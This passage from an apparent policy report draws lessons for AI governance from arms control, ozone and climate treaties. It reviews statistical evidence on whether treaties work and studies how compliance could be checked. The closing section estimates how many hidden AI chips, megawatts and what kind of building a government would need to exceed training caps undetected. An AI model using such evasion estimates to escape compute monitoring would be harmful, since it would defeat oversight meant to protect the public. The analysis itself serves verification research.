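The landmine and cluster munition treaties went ahead without the largest military powers, but treaties on weapons of mass destruction could not, because the superpowers held most of the weapons. In June 1946, ten months after the bombing of Hiroshima, the American delegate Bernard Baruch made the first attempt, proposing that an international authority control all dangerous atomic activities. The authority would have inspectors, and no state could veto the punishment of a violator. The United States would give up its bombs once the system was working. The Soviet Union wanted the bombs destroyed first and refused to give up its veto. A UN commission endorsed the plan that December by ten votes to none, with the Soviet Union and Poland abstaining, but it never became a treaty.

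Seventeen years later the two countries agreed on a test ban that left out underground tests. They had been negotiating a complete ban since 1958 but were stuck on underground explosions, which looked like small earthquakes on a seismograph. By early 1963 the Americans wanted at least seven inspections a year on Soviet territory, and the Soviets offered three at most. After the Cuban missile crisis of October 1962, both leaders were keener to reach an agreement. They settled for banning only tests in the atmosphere, in space and under water, which each side could detect from outside the other's borders. Diplomats finished the treaty in Moscow in less than two weeks.

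The test ban greatly reduced radioactive fallout, although France went on testing in the atmosphere until 1974 and China until 1980. It did little to slow the arms race. The United States carried out more nuclear tests after the treaty than before it, nearly all of them underground.

The Biological Weapons Convention was more ambitious, since it banned the development, production and possession of a whole class of weapons. President Nixon had already renounced biological weapons for the United States in 1969. His advisers considered them slow, unpredictable and unnecessary for a country with nuclear weapons. The Soviet Union had wanted the treaty to cover chemical weapons too but dropped this demand in 1971. The convention has no inspection system. A member that suspects another can complain to the UN Security Council, where the Soviet Union could veto any action against itself.

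The Soviet Union signed the Biological Weapons Convention in 1972 and then greatly expanded its biological weapons programme, partly inside a supposedly civilian organisation called Biopreparat. In 1979 anthrax escaped from a military plant in Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people, and the authorities blamed contaminated meat. Western governments suspected the truth but did not learn how large the programme was until a senior scientist defected in 1989. President Yeltsin acknowledged the programme in 1992, 17 years after the convention entered into force.

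Under the earlier enforcement formula, with the same payoffs and one round a year, a 17-year delay in detection would require patience of about 0.96 to deter cheating. Even quick detection might not have been enough, because the obvious way to punish a cheat is to resume the banned activity, and the United States did not want biological weapons. When a weapon seems useless, a treaty banning it is easy to join, but threatening to bring the weapon back does little to deter cheating. The Americans lost little by complying, since they had given up the weapons before there was a treaty. A country that stopped developing AI because it trusted a similar promise might lose far more.

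Negotiators on chemical weapons insisted on inspections. Iraq had gassed Iranian soldiers and its own Kurdish citizens during the 1980s, which made the weapons look more dangerous and more likely to spread. Mikhail Gorbachev accepted inspections on Soviet territory in 1987, and in 1991 President Bush dropped an American demand to keep a small stockpile until every country able to make the weapons had joined. The Conference on Disarmament in Geneva, which also works by consensus, completed the treaty's text in 1992. Members may not trade certain chemicals with non-members, so American chemical companies, afraid of losing sales abroad, urged the Senate to ratify the treaty.

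By July 2023 inspectors had verified the destruction of every stockpile that members of the Chemical Weapons Convention had declared, more than 72,000 tonnes. Some governments still cheated. Syria went on using chemical weapons after it joined in 2013. International investigators attributed several of the attacks to the Syrian government, while Russia used its veto in the Security Council to protect it. Britain held Russia itself responsible for a nerve agent attack in Salisbury in 2018.

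### Ozone and carbon

The Montreal Protocol is the usual example of a treaty that worked. It dealt with CFCs, chemicals that were used in refrigerators and spray cans and that destroy the ozone protecting people from ultraviolet light. In 1985 British scientists reported a hole in the ozone layer over Antarctica. Its cause was still uncertain when diplomats met in Montreal two years later, so they acted largely on a forecast. The protocol originally required industrial countries to halve their use of CFCs, and in 1990 the parties agreed to eliminate them.

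Several features made it unusually strong:

- Members stopped trading CFCs with outsiders, which removed the benefit of staying out.
- Developing countries got an extra ten years and, from 1990, a fund that paid their additional costs. China and India joined soon afterwards.
- A two-thirds majority can speed up the elimination of a chemical that the protocol already covers, and the decision binds members who voted against it.

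The last provision comes close to giving the parties a legislature, although each state had to consent to it when it joined.

Substitutes for CFCs are part of the explanation for the Montreal Protocol, but they arrived later than many accounts suggest. DuPont, the largest producer, indicated in 1986 that it could have alternatives ready in about five years if regulation created a market for them. The prospect of a treaty therefore helped produce the substitutes that made it affordable. The United States also had reason to act whatever other countries did, because officials estimated that the health benefits to Americans alone far exceeded the cost.

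The parties to the Montreal Protocol have eliminated about 99 per cent of the chemicals it controls. When factories in eastern China secretly resumed making one of them, a CFC, scientists noticed the gas in the atmosphere and reported it in 2018, and emissions soon fell again. Anyone with the right instruments can detect CFC emissions from another country, just as they could detect nuclear tests in the atmosphere.

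Climate negotiators borrowed much of this design for the Kyoto Protocol. It bound industrial countries to cut emissions by an average of about 5 per cent from 1990 levels by 2008–12, but set no binding targets for developing countries. The protocol had no comparable trade measures, and there was no cheap replacement for coal and oil. Five months before the Kyoto conference, the US Senate voted 95 to 0 against any treaty that bound the United States but not developing countries. The United States signed the protocol but never ratified it, and Canada withdrew in 2011 without penalty.

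The countries that stayed in the Kyoto Protocol complied with it, some by buying credits and others because their economies had collapsed after communism. Global carbon dioxide emissions still rose by about half between 1990 and 2012. The protocol was binding and precise, and experts reviewed each country's figures, but participants could comply fully without stopping the increase.

### Which conditions mattered

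People looking for a model for AI usually pick one feature of these treaties, such as the inspections for chemical weapons or the change of forum for landmines. The table checks six such features against all the cases. A case supports a feature if the feature was present in a success or absent from a failure. The Baruch plan, the Biological Weapons Convention in its first two decades and Kyoto count as failures. The landmine and cluster munition treaties count as successes because they changed what their members did, though someone who mainly wanted to restrain the great powers could reasonably call them failures.

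| Condition | Cases that support it | Cases that contradict it |
|---|---|---|
| States give up little of value | Blinding lasers, test ban, ozone. The Baruch plan and Kyoto failed when the stakes were high. | Britain gave up cluster munitions it had recently used. Washington thought germ weapons nearly useless, but Moscow built more. |
| Substitutes exist | Ozone, test ban (underground tests), cluster munitions (the exempted types). Kyoto had few. | Biological weapons. The Soviet Union had nuclear weapons and cheated anyway. |
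| A shock comes first | Test ban (Cuba), chemical weapons (Iraq), cluster munitions (Lebanon) | Blinding lasers had no shock. The Baruch plan followed Hiroshima and failed. |
| A leading power is in favour | Test ban, ozone, chemical weapons. Kyoto failed after the United States left. | Landmines and cluster munitions succeeded without one. The Baruch plan had American support. |
| Others can verify compliance | Test ban, ozone, chemical weapons. Biological weapons had no inspections. | Blinding lasers had none either. Kyoto had reliable figures. |
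| Negotiators change forum | Landmines, cluster munitions | Blinding lasers and chemical weapons succeeded under consensus. |

Every condition has exceptions. The first two have the fewest, and they overlap, since an army needs a weapon less when it has a replacement. They are also the easiest to misjudge in hindsight, because once a ban has held for 30 years, people tend to assume that nobody wanted the weapon much.

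Verification seems to matter most when a government is tempted to cheat. The ban on blinding lasers didn't need inspectors, but the Soviet Union might have hidden chemical weapons as it hid its biological weapons. A leading power's support matters when that power owns most of what the treaty would ban. Canada and Norway could protect Cambodian farmers from some landmines without American help, but they could not have ended American nuclear tests.

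Nine cases are too few to test six conditions. If each condition is either present or absent, there are 64 possible combinations, and most of them have no case. The cases also influenced one another, since the organisers of the cluster munition talks copied the landmine talks. Historians write less about alarms that led nowhere than about famous treaties, so almost any short list makes binding agreement look more common than it is. Statistical studies of many treaties deal with some of these problems. The nine cases can show that an outcome is possible, such as a consensus body producing a deep treaty with inspections, but they can't be used to estimate reliably how likely it is.

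### Taking autonomous weapons out of the CCW

Løvold and Hannon both argued after the November conference that supporters of a treaty should now pursue it elsewhere. Tariq Rauf, a former International Atomic Energy Agency official, said that the states most committed to binding rules were increasingly prepared to do so if the CCW remained blocked. But he expected them to wait to see the results of the expert group's work in 2027 and 2028, according to Deen (2026) in *UN’s Attempt to Regulate Killer Robots Hits a Dead End*.

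Bruun and colleagues describe two alternatives to the Geneva talks. The General Assembly, which can decide by majority, could take up the issue, or willing states could negotiate outside the UN, as they did on landmines and cluster munitions. The Assembly's 2025 consultations in New York covered a wider range of issues than the Geneva talks, which are mostly about the laws of war. States discussed police use of autonomous weapons and the risk that armed groups would get them.

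Supporters have taken disputed treaties to the Assembly before, with mixed results.

| Treaty | Vote in the Assembly | Afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| Comprehensive nuclear test ban, 1996, after India blocked it in the Conference on Disarmament | 158 to 3 | Not in force. All 44 countries on a list must ratify it, and nine have not or have withdrawn their ratification. |
| Arms Trade Treaty, 2013, after Iran, North Korea and Syria blocked it at a UN conference | 154 to 3 | In force since 2014. China joined, Russia did not, and the United States signed but never ratified. |
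| Treaty on the Prohibition of Nuclear Weapons, 2017 | 122 to 1 (at a conference that the Assembly convened) | In force since 2021. No country with nuclear weapons has joined. |

Taking a treaty out of a consensus body allowed its text to be adopted each time, but did not ensure that the most important states would ratify it. The rule for entry into force then determined who could hold up the treaty. The landmine convention needed 40 ratifications from any states, so no particular state could stop it. The 1996 test ban cannot enter into force until 44 listed countries have all ratified it, which gives each of them a veto.

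Time would not be the main obstacle. According to Bot Mutiny, Bonnie Docherty of Human Rights Watch told the *Guardian* that states can negotiate a treaty within 15 months, the time it took to get from the Oslo meeting on cluster munitions to the text agreed in Dublin. The seven states that wanted a protocol in 2027 asked for only 25 days of negotiations (Løvold, 2026, *Cross-regional group of seven moves to launch AI weapons treaty talks*). The 2028 proposal, by Ambassador Elmer Schialer of Peru, provided for 30 days over two years (Løvold, 2026, *AI weapons treaty talks to conclude by 2028, CCW committee chair proposes*). The United States proposed five more years of talks on optional guidelines.

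The number of supporting countries would not be an obstacle either. *US will say "no" to global ban on killer robots* (Edwards, 2026) reports that Stop Killer Robots counts 130 countries in favour of a binding instrument and only about a dozen against. That is more than signed the landmine convention in Ottawa, though telling campaigners you support a treaty is a smaller step than signing it.

A bigger difficulty is who the supporters are. Britain, France, Germany and Japan, which had large arsenals and arms industries, joined the landmine and cluster treaties. In November, two EU diplomats told Politico that Britain, Japan, South Korea, Turkey and Israel were among the states resisting binding rules. Stanciuc reports that France wanted a document with binding and non-binding parts, and that Germany wanted an "international instrument". Unless some of these governments change their minds,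 as Britain did in Dublin, a separate treaty would begin with members that have less to give up than the members of the earlier treaties did.

Autonomous weapons also seem to meet the other conditions less well than blinding lasers did. Drones account for most of this year's casualties in Ukraine, according to a US defense secretary's statement quoted by Deen. People still steer most of these drones, so remote control is a possible substitute for autonomy, but an enemy can jam the signal, and a drone that picks its own target keeps working. The Pentagon created an Autonomous Warfare Command in October. There has been no single disaster comparable to Lebanon in 2006 that most governments blame on the weapons' autonomy.

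South Africa and Singapore, which want any agreement to include the military powers, can point to the cluster munition treaty as a warning. Many of the countries that joined it got rid of their cluster munitions, but some of the largest users kept using them. Bruun and colleagues found that most states still preferred the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), which meets in Geneva, and regarded the meetings in New York as a supplement. A separate treaty might also make a wider agreement less likely if its members later refused a weaker text that Russia and the United States could accept. About 50 states refused such a text on cluster munitions in 2011.

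One answer to this objection is that states outside a treaty sometimes accept its limits later. Hiebert, in *Prospects Have Dimmed for Autonomous Weapons Guardrails*, argues that middle powers should draw up a code of conduct now and have it ready for when military powers see its value. The United States took 50 years to ratify the 1925 ban on using gas and germs in war, and France and China eventually stopped testing nuclear weapons in the atmosphere without joining the treaty that bans it. But France had carried out dozens of such tests by then, and it stopped once it could test underground.

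The supporters also have to decide whether to wait for the expert group. In 1996 and 2006, CCW members had clearly either finished with the subject or refused to take it up, so Canada and Norway could tell hesitant governments that there was nothing more to gain from the talks in Geneva. Under the new mandate, those governments can say that talks will continue until 2028. By then more armies will have bought autonomous weapons, trained soldiers to use them and built plans around them, as they had with landmines by the time delegates met in Vienna.

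## Statistical studies of treaties: does binding form change behaviour?

Researchers who have compared large numbers of treaties, including obscure ones, have found much weaker effects on government behaviour than diplomats might hope for, but they disagree about how far to trust that result. Campaigners for an AI treaty assume it would change how governments behave. The landmine and ozone treaties support that assumption, but they are famous partly because they went well.

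### What 224 evaluations found

In 2022 Steven Hoffman and colleagues published the first systematic review of this research in the Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences. Two of them summarise it for policymakers in Poirier and Hoffman, *Most Existing International Treaties Do Not Work*. The team searched about 24,000 records and found 224 studies that put a number on a treaty's effect. Only about 82 gave enough detail to combine, and these covered 53 treaties, Poirier explained in an interview, Nautilus' *Do International Treaties Work?*

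The studies measured outcomes as different as trade flows, pollution and torture. To compare them, the team converted each result into a Z-statistic by dividing the estimated effect by its standard error, which measures the estimate's uncertainty. Chance alone would rarely produce a value above about 2.

Trade and finance treaties consistently had their intended effects. In the other five policy areas (the environment, human rights, humanitarian crises, maritime issues and security), the team found no significant benefit. Some treaties were associated with harm. Countries that joined the Convention on the Rights of the Child, for example, had more child labour afterwards.

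The team also tested whether provisions for transparency, oversight, complaints or enforcement were associated with better results outside trade and finance. Only enforcement made a measurable difference. The team counted a treaty as having enforcement if a court, committee or other authority could impose a specific penalty, such as a fine or expulsion. It had announced the comparisons by policy area and enforcement in the review's protocol, *International law’s effects on health and its social determinants*, so it did not choose them after seeing the results.

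The finding about enforcement is much weaker than it sounds, because few of the treaties had any means of enforcement. The counts below come from Down To Earth's *More harm than good*.

| Policy area | Treaties analysed | Treaties with enforcement |
|---|---|---|
| Trade and finance | 20 | 9 |
| Environment | 5 | 2 |
| Human rights, humanitarian crises, maritime issues and security combined | 28 | 0 |

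Outside trade and finance, the case for enforcement depends on two environmental treaties, and anything else those two had in common could explain their results. Within trade and finance, where the review covered nine treaties with enforcement and 11 without, Poirier said enforcement made no difference. Security treaties are the most similar to an agreement on autonomous weapons or an AI race, but none in the review had enforcement, so it can't show whether enforcement would have helped.

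Z-statistics may also make trade treaties look more effective relative to other treaties, because they rise with the amount of data as well as the size of the effect. Suppose two studies each find that a treaty improved something by 2 per cent. If one has a standard error of 2 and the other, with 16 times as much data, has a standard error of 0.5, their Z-statistics are 1 and 4, and only the second looks like a success. Economists have trade figures for thousands of pairs of countries every year, while only a few dozen countries have weapons programmes that anyone could study. Poirier and Hoffman acknowledge that some treaties may look ineffective only because nobody has studied them rigorously enough.

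### High compliance with easy promises

Lawyers sometimes defend treaties by pointing out that governments usually comply with them. In the early 1990s, scholars known as the managerial school concluded from this that enforcement matters little. They attributed most breaches to unclear wording or a lack of money and expertise, which consultation and technical help could fix.

Downs, Rocke and Barsoom (1996), in *Is the Good News about Compliance Good News for Cooperation?*, accepted that compliance with treaties was high but not the conclusion others drew from it. They imagined a school board member who cuts rehearsals by 75 per cent and finds that the orchestras make no more mistakes than orchestras in a district without cuts. The orchestras may have switched to easier music. Governments similarly choose the commitments they will be judged on, and they seldom spend years negotiating a treaty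 that they expect to break.

Compliance rates can be misleading. Suppose 50 of 100 countries already test AI models before release, and a new treaty requires testing. Forty-five of the countries that test join, along with five that don't test but want the prestige. The compliance rate is 90 percent, even though no country has changed its behaviour.

- Of the 50 members, 45 test their models, so compliance is 90 per cent.
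- Of the 50 non-members, five test their models, which is 10 per cent.

A researcher who compared the two groups would credit the treaty with an improvement of 80 percentage points, when its true effect is zero. A researcher could also underestimate a treaty's effect. If a treaty required countries to halve their emissions and every member cut them by 40 per cent, none would have complied, but the treaty might still have achieved a great deal.

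Downs and colleagues argue that deeper treaties need more enforcement, because a country gains more by cheating on a demanding rule than on an easy one. In their model, two countries each start with a 100 per cent tariff. A treaty that cuts tariffs by 5 per cent is stable if a country that cheats loses the other's cooperation for two periods, but even permanent punishment can't sustain a cut of more than about 37 per cent.

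Their historical evidence fits the argument fairly well. The first agreements from the Strategic Arms Limitation Talks between the United States and the Soviet Union required few sacrifices, and the second of them, SALT II, would have allowed the number of nuclear weapons to rise by 50–70 per cent. The much more ambitious Washington Naval Treaty of the 1920s had serious compliance problems. The Japanese cruiser Atago, for example, exceeded its announced size by 20 per cent. When governments deepened their trade commitments in the 1990s, they also strengthened enforcement. A country that lost a trade dispute could previously veto the ruling, but under the World Trade Organization a ruling stands unless every member, including the winner, agrees to reject it.

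Some cases are harder to classify. Downs and colleagues regarded the Montreal Protocol on ozone as shallow, partly because most of the early cuts in CFCs came before countries ratified it. But companies may have made those cuts because they expected the treaty. The 1991 START treaty cut the superpowers' accountable warheads by about 40 per cent without formal penalties, which looks like a counterexample. Downs and colleagues replied that the Soviet system was collapsing, so nobody knows how many warheads Moscow would have kept without the treaty.

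### The dispute over the IMF

To separate a treaty's effect from countries' reasons for joining it, researchers need to know what members would have done had they not joined. Political scientists have argued about this most carefully over Article VIII of the International Monetary Fund (IMF)'s governing treaty. Countries that accept the article promise not to restrict payments for imports and other current transactions with foreigners. Beth Simmons found in 2000 that accepting it made a country up to 27 percentage points less likely to impose restrictions, after allowing for measurable differences such as economic conditions. She argued that governments used the promise to reassure investors and would damage their reputations by breaking it.

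The raw difference was larger. In data for up to 133 countries between 1967 and 1997, countries that had signed the IMF article restricted payments in 26 per cent of yearly observations, compared with 76 per cent for other countries. But von Stein (2005), in *Do Treaties Constrain or Screen?*, found that much of the change came before signing, with the share of future signatories that had restrictions falling from 70 to 31 per cent in roughly the four years before they signed. IMF officials generally encouraged countries to remove their restrictions before accepting the article.

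Von Stein compared this to a drug trial in which patients choose whether to take the drug. A government committed to open markets is more likely to sign and also more likely to leave payments unrestricted, and no data set records how committed it is. She used a statistical model that estimates the influence of such hidden factors and concluded that the legal promise itself did little to constrain governments.

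In *The Constraining Power of International Treaties*, Simmons and Hopkins (2005) replied to von Stein that a treaty can both attract governments that mean to comply and keep them complying when they are later tempted to stop. A government that removes restrictions because it is about to make a binding promise is also responding to the treaty, so on that view von Stein subtracted part of the effect she was trying to measure.

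They also disputed her calculations. By their account, her model reduced the largest estimate from 27 percentage points to 13. When they reran it assuming that hidden factors played no role, the estimate was 16 points, so selection explained only about 3 points of the 14-point drop. Most of the rest came from other modelling choices, especially how each model handled the time since a country's last restriction. They then compared signatories with similar non-signatories and found effects close to the original ones.

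That last method, called matching, pairs countries only on characteristics that researchers can measure, so it doesn't resolve von Stein's concern about hidden commitment. Her model accounts for hidden factors but relies on strong assumptions about how they are distributed. The treaty probably had some effect in the first years after a country lifted its restrictions, when it was most likely to reimpose them, but reasonable choices by the researcher can double or halve the estimated effect.

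Article VIII is also a favourable case for Simmons's theory. Companies notice quickly when a government stops them from paying foreign suppliers, and investors can respond by moving their money. A government that secretly broke a limit on training AI models would face no such reaction until somebody found out.

### What states put in their treaties

Treaties vary a great deal in how they deal with cheating and surprises. In *(Re)discovering the continent*, Koremenos (2016) examined a random sample of agreements on economics, the environment, human rights and security from the United Nations Treaty Series. Random sampling avoids the usual concentration on famous treaties.

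| Provision | How common it is | When states tend to want it |
|---|---|---|
| Dispute settlement | About half of agreements, but less than a third of environmental ones | They fear that others will interpret the rules to suit themselves |
| Monitoring | Just over half | They can't easily tell what others are doing |
| Punishment | Almost half of economic and human rights agreements, and far fewer environmental and security ones | Each could gain by cheating while the others comply |
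| An end date | Over 80 per cent of economic agreements and just over half of environmental ones | They are unsure how the agreement will turn out |
| Withdrawal | The typical agreement allows it | They want a way out if the results are bad |
| Escape clause, which lets a party suspend its duties temporarily | The typical agreement has none | They expect occasional shocks but want the agreement to survive |

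Koremenos argues that governments choose these provisions to fit the problem they face. Countries agreeing on a technical standard may argue over which one to adopt, but none gains by abandoning it later, so they have little need for punishment. Countries limiting pollution are tempted to free-ride, so they need it more. Governments' care over such details suggests they expect treaties to matter, though it doesn't prove they are right.

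Most treaties in the sample have an end date, and most allow withdrawal, which weakens the argument that binding rules are too rigid for a fast-changing technology. Governments could agree to binding limits on AI for three years and then renegotiate them.

Governments often include monitoring in disarmament agreements. International organisations have a formal role in monitoring 63 per cent of those in the sample, compared with less than a quarter of other security agreements. Governments are more reluctant to write down punishments. In an earlier paper, Koremenos (2011) suggested that states sometimes leave punishment out to keep their options open or to satisfy a varied membership, while understanding that violators could still be punished. The Non-Proliferation Treaty contains no sanctions, but the UN Security Council has imposed them on North Korea and Iran over their nuclear programmes.

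This complicates the 2022 review, in which Hoffman's team classified treaties by their formal mechanisms. The team counted no human rights treaty as having enforcement, whereas Koremenos found punishment provisions in almost half of the human rights agreements in her sample. The samples differ, but the definitions must differ too. The review included the European Convention on Human Rights, whose court can order governments to pay compensation. Hoffman's team presumably counted the court as a complaint mechanism rather than as enforcement.

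The comparison also has a selection problem. If states add punishments where cheating is most tempting, a simple comparison will understate how much punishment helps. If they accept punishments only when they are confident of complying, the comparison will overstate it. Two treaties are too few to correct for both biases.

### Effects that are slow or hard to see

Defenders of treaties argue that statistical studies measure the wrong kind of change, because a treaty may have little effect for a decade and then decide a court case. After Uruguay required large health warnings on cigarette packets, the tobacco company Philip Morris challenged the requirement before an international tribunal. *The WHO FCTC's lessons for addressing the commercial determinants of health* describes the World Health Organization's tobacco convention as having been of "paramount importance" in Uruguay's defence.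 A study of smoking rates in the convention's first years would not have captured this legal effect.

*Impact of the WHO Framework Convention on Tobacco Control* lists other indirect routes, including public awareness, social pressure and a higher place on the political agenda. It tests for their combined effect with an interrupted time series, which projects the pre-treaty trend in cigarette consumption forward and looks for a departure from it. This method captures indirect effects without tracing them, but it can miss the effect of a treaty that keeps an existing decline going. If consumption was falling by 2 per cent a year and would have levelled off without the treaty, a continued fall of 2 per cent a year would look like no effect.

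Comparing members with outsiders can understate a treaty's effect, because the stigma it creates can also change the behaviour of countries that never join. If a treaty reduces the use of a weapon by 30 percentage points among members and by 20 among outsiders, the comparison would show a benefit of only 10. Human rights studies also depend on outside monitors, who may look harder and apply stricter standards over time. A country can then get worse scores while treating people better, which might explain some of the apparent harm in the 2022 review.

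These objections are fair, but they make the case for treaties hard to disprove, since a defender can always say that the effect hasn't arrived yet. In the 2022 review, researchers found larger effects when they evaluated treaties at signature than at ratification or entry into force, which doesn't support the idea that treaties work through slow legal processes. Poirier and Hoffman suggest that the contact and publicity around negotiations may matter more than the law that follows.

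If they are right, a well-publicised declaration on AI might achieve about as much as a treaty. But the same pattern would appear if governments changed their behaviour early because they expected to be legally bound. A study that measures change from the date a treaty enters into force would include those early changes in its baseline. To distinguish these explanations, researchers would need to compare treaties with declarations containing the same commitments, but the 2022 review included only treaties. Its results therefore address the broader question of whether having a treaty helps, rather than whether its binding form does.

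### Applying the findings to AI

Too few AI treaties exist to study statistically, so people who design them have to borrow from other fields. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (2025) describes how scholars draw on the International Atomic Energy Agency and a few arms control treaties. These examples are useful as designs but are a selected sample. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), which includes a full draft text, acknowledges that earlier agreements show similar mechanisms are feasible but do not guarantee that they would work for AI.

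*International Agreements on AI Safety* (2025) cites the 2022 review as evidence that treaties work better if they deal with trade or finance and provide for enforcement. This combines two separate findings, since trade treaties did well with or without enforcement. Adding trade benefits to an AI safety treaty would not necessarily make it perform like a trade treaty, because countries usually lower tariffs to get trade they want, whereas a country that stops training a powerful model gives up something it wants.

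*The Manhattan Trap* (2025) takes nearly the opposite view of enforcement. It argues that a race to superintelligence is so dangerous for everyone that, once leaders understood this, a treaty would probably need little enforcement. Stopping such a race would be an enormous change, but this argument need not contradict the link between depth and punishment, because Downs and colleagues derived that link for situations like the prisoner's dilemma, where countries gain by cheating. In a stag hunt, a treaty could move countries all the way from racing to restraint, and each would then prefer to keep it.

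The answer may change as the technology spreads. Koopmanschap and Barten (2026) point out in *How to Catch a GPU* that dangerous AI may require less computing power over time, which would put it within reach of more actors. A treaty would then need stronger penalties, because some of those actors would probably think the danger was exaggerated.

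## Studies of whether compliance could be checked

Penalties can deter cheating only if the other parties find out about it. Nobody can tell from the outside whether a drone needs a person to choose its targets, though records made during an attack could settle the question later. Governments could probably find a rival's largest data centres, but they have no proven way to check what happens inside without learning secrets the rival has good reason to protect.

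### Why a state might refuse inspectors

Coe and Vaynman (2019), in *Why Arms Control Is So Rare*, ask why states seldom limit their weapons when an agreement could save both sides the cost of an arms race. Fear of cheating is the obvious answer, but a state can usually prove that it is complying by letting the other side look. Coe and Vaynman argue that this access is itself the problem, because inspectors may learn things that make the inspected state easier to attack. Their argument has six steps:

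1. Two states would both gain from a deal in which one gives up a weapon and the other offers something in return.
2. The first state has a reason to cheat, so it will comply only if the chance of detection is high enough. This is the transparency requirement.
3. The other state may achieve that chance with its own satellites and spies. The two can then make a "closed" deal, without inspections.
4. If satellites and spies aren't enough, the first state has to admit inspectors or hand over information. This is an "open" deal.
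5. Inspectors looking for a banned weapon may also discover weaknesses in a base's defences. If they learn too much, their government may prefer exploiting the knowledge to keeping the deal. The first state will therefore show only so much, which is the security requirement.
6. An open deal is possible only if the least openness that deters cheating is no more than the most openness that is safe.

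Suppose a state gains 6 by cheating successfully and loses 4 if the other side catches it. It will comply if the chance of detection is at least 60 per cent. If satellites provide a 30 per cent chance, and inspections can safely raise it to 70, the two states can agree on any level of inspection that makes detection 60 to 70 per cent likely. But if successful cheating is worth 16, the chance of detection has to be at least 80 per cent, and no level of inspection satisfies both states.

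The trade-off is mild for things that are large, slow to build and unlike anything civilian, such as warships, but severe for things that a state can make quickly in many ordinary-looking places, especially if those places hold other secrets.

In Coe and Vaynman's model, a deal would always be possible without the trade-off, even if cheating could bring a decisive advantage. With near-perfect monitoring, the other state would notice the cheating at once and be no worse off than if it had never signed. This result is encouraging for AI, but it depends on the assumption that a state can't arm very much before its rival reacts, which might not hold after a sudden breakthrough in AI.

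In Coe and Vaynman's most striking case, Iraq had suspended its programmes for weapons of mass destruction by 1996 but kept obstructing inspectors because it feared that the United States would use what they learned to overthrow Saddam Hussein. Between the world wars, Britain resisted inspections that might expose its military weaknesses, while France wanted them to watch Germany. The great powers managed to limit battleships, which spies could count. These cases show that the security risks of inspections can hinder arms control, but Coe and Vaynman chose them, so they don't establish how often those risks are the main obstacle.

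### Drones that look the same

Checking compliance without being too intrusive is very hard for autonomous weapons. Altmann (2024) explains in *Verification Is Possible* that the same drone can attack under remote control or on its own, depending on its software. Armies would consider an inspection of that software far too intrusive, and they could install a different version as soon as the inspectors left. According to a working paper from the International Committee for Robot Arms Control (ICRAC, 2018), a weapon that already finds and ranks targets, and needs only a person's approval to attack, may require just one software switch to become fully autonomous.

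A ban on all armed drones would be much easier to check, because inspectors could look for guns, bomb bays and attachment points under the wings. But about 40 countries already have armed drones, and Altmann thinks they won't give them up soon. JAPCC's *Arms Control of Unmanned Weapons Systems*, from a NATO-affiliated research centre, warns that armies can sometimes swap a drone's weapons and software, so an inspection may show only how it was equipped that day.

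Altmann and the physicist Mark Gubrud propose checking attacks afterwards:

1. During each attack, the control station records what the operator saw and did, and the weapon records when it fired. The army keeps both recordings.
2. A computer turns each recording into a hash, a short code that would come out differently if anyone changed the recording. Nobody can work backwards from the code to the recording.
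3. The control station sends its code to the weapon, which stores it. This is evidence that the two were in contact.
4. Inspectors collect the codes regularly. Months later they request some of the recordings, check them against the codes and see whether a person controlled the attack.

Recordings of attacks would reach inspectors only when they are no longer useful to an enemy, which eases the trade-off between checking compliance and protecting military secrets. Recording would also be cheap, since armies already routinely record remote-controlled attacks.

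The scheme works best for attacks that inspectors know about. An army could switch off the recorder and deny making the attack. An enemy could also jam the link between operator and weapon, and this risk is one of the main reasons armies want autonomy. The scheme also gives no warning before a war that a fleet of legal drones is about to be turned into illegal ones. Altmann acknowledges that researchers still need to study how states might cheat.

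Whether compliance can be checked also depends on what the rule requires. Altmann's records would suit a treaty that required a person to control every attack. The text from Geneva calls for "control and human judgment", which some states think a commander can exercise by setting limits in advance. Inspectors would then have to judge whether those limits were tight enough, which they couldn't determine from a recording.

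Investigators can also look for clues that an army unintentionally leaves when it uses autonomous weapons. Kallenborn (2025), in *Verifying Who Pulled the Trigger*, suggests watching for drones that react faster than any human could and for swarms too large for human operators. Russia and Ukraine have lost huge numbers of drones, and investigators can take apart the wrecks. A drone with no means of receiving commands was probably autonomous, while one without a specialised AI chip probably was not. But military drones may encrypt their data or destroy themselves, and hundreds of drones following preprogrammed routes can resemble an autonomous swarm. Kallenborn expects such checks to discourage the worst abuses but not to stop all use of autonomous weapons.

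### Finding a hidden data centre

Agreements on training advanced AI may be easier to verify because training takes thousands of specialised chips, which few companies can make. Koopmanschap and Barten note that TSMC in Taiwan makes almost all the advanced logic chips, three firms make the fast memory they need, and only ASML makes the machines that print the chips' finest circuits. Inspectors at a handful of factories could register every new chip and track it to a data centre.

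Chips already in use are harder to trace. The research group Epoch AI matched 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million advanced AI chips to the companies that own them. Koopmanschap and Barten think further work could trace many of the rest, leaving around a million unaccounted for.

A government that secretly assembled 10,000 chips equivalent to Nvidia's H100, a common AI chip, would need about 10 megawatts of electricity and about 2,000 square metres of space. It would also need cooling towers or large water-cooled chillers. Only 3 per cent of American commercial buildings of up to 18,500 square metres have a cooling tower, so a row of towers beside such a small building would look odd in a satellite image. In one test, a program for spotting data centres found every site above 10 megawatts but missed all four below that level.

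Electricity records, if the power company shared them, would show a high and almost constant load day and night. Cryptocurrency mines and some factories have a similar pattern. Neither the images nor the records would show whether the chips were training a new model, answering customers' questions or simulating the climate.

How much this matters depends on the limit on training compute. A draft treaty by Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025), which would halt progress towards superintelligence, caps training at 10²⁴ operations per model. The loosest caps Koopmanschap and Barten found in other proposals are 1,000 times higher. The times below assume that each chip performs 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations a second, about 40 per cent of an H100's maximum.

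| Hidden chips | Power | What is visible outside | Time to reach 10²⁴ | Time to reach 10²⁷ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | 100 MW | A very large cooling plant | 7 hours | 9.5 months |
| 10,000 | 10 MW | Cooling towers or large chillers, unusual for the building's size | 3 days | 8 years |
| 1,000 | 1 MW | Chillers like those on hospitals and hotels | 29 days | 79 years |
| 100 | 0.1 MW | A 12-metre container with ordinary air conditioning | 9.5 months | 790 years |

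To exceed the looser cap within a year, a government would need a site that satellites would probably find, but it could exceed the stricter cap in a month with a building that looks like a hotel. The treaty proposed by Scher and colleagues would require monitoring of clusters as small as 16 H100s, so finding undeclared ones would depend on chip records, whistleblowers and spies.

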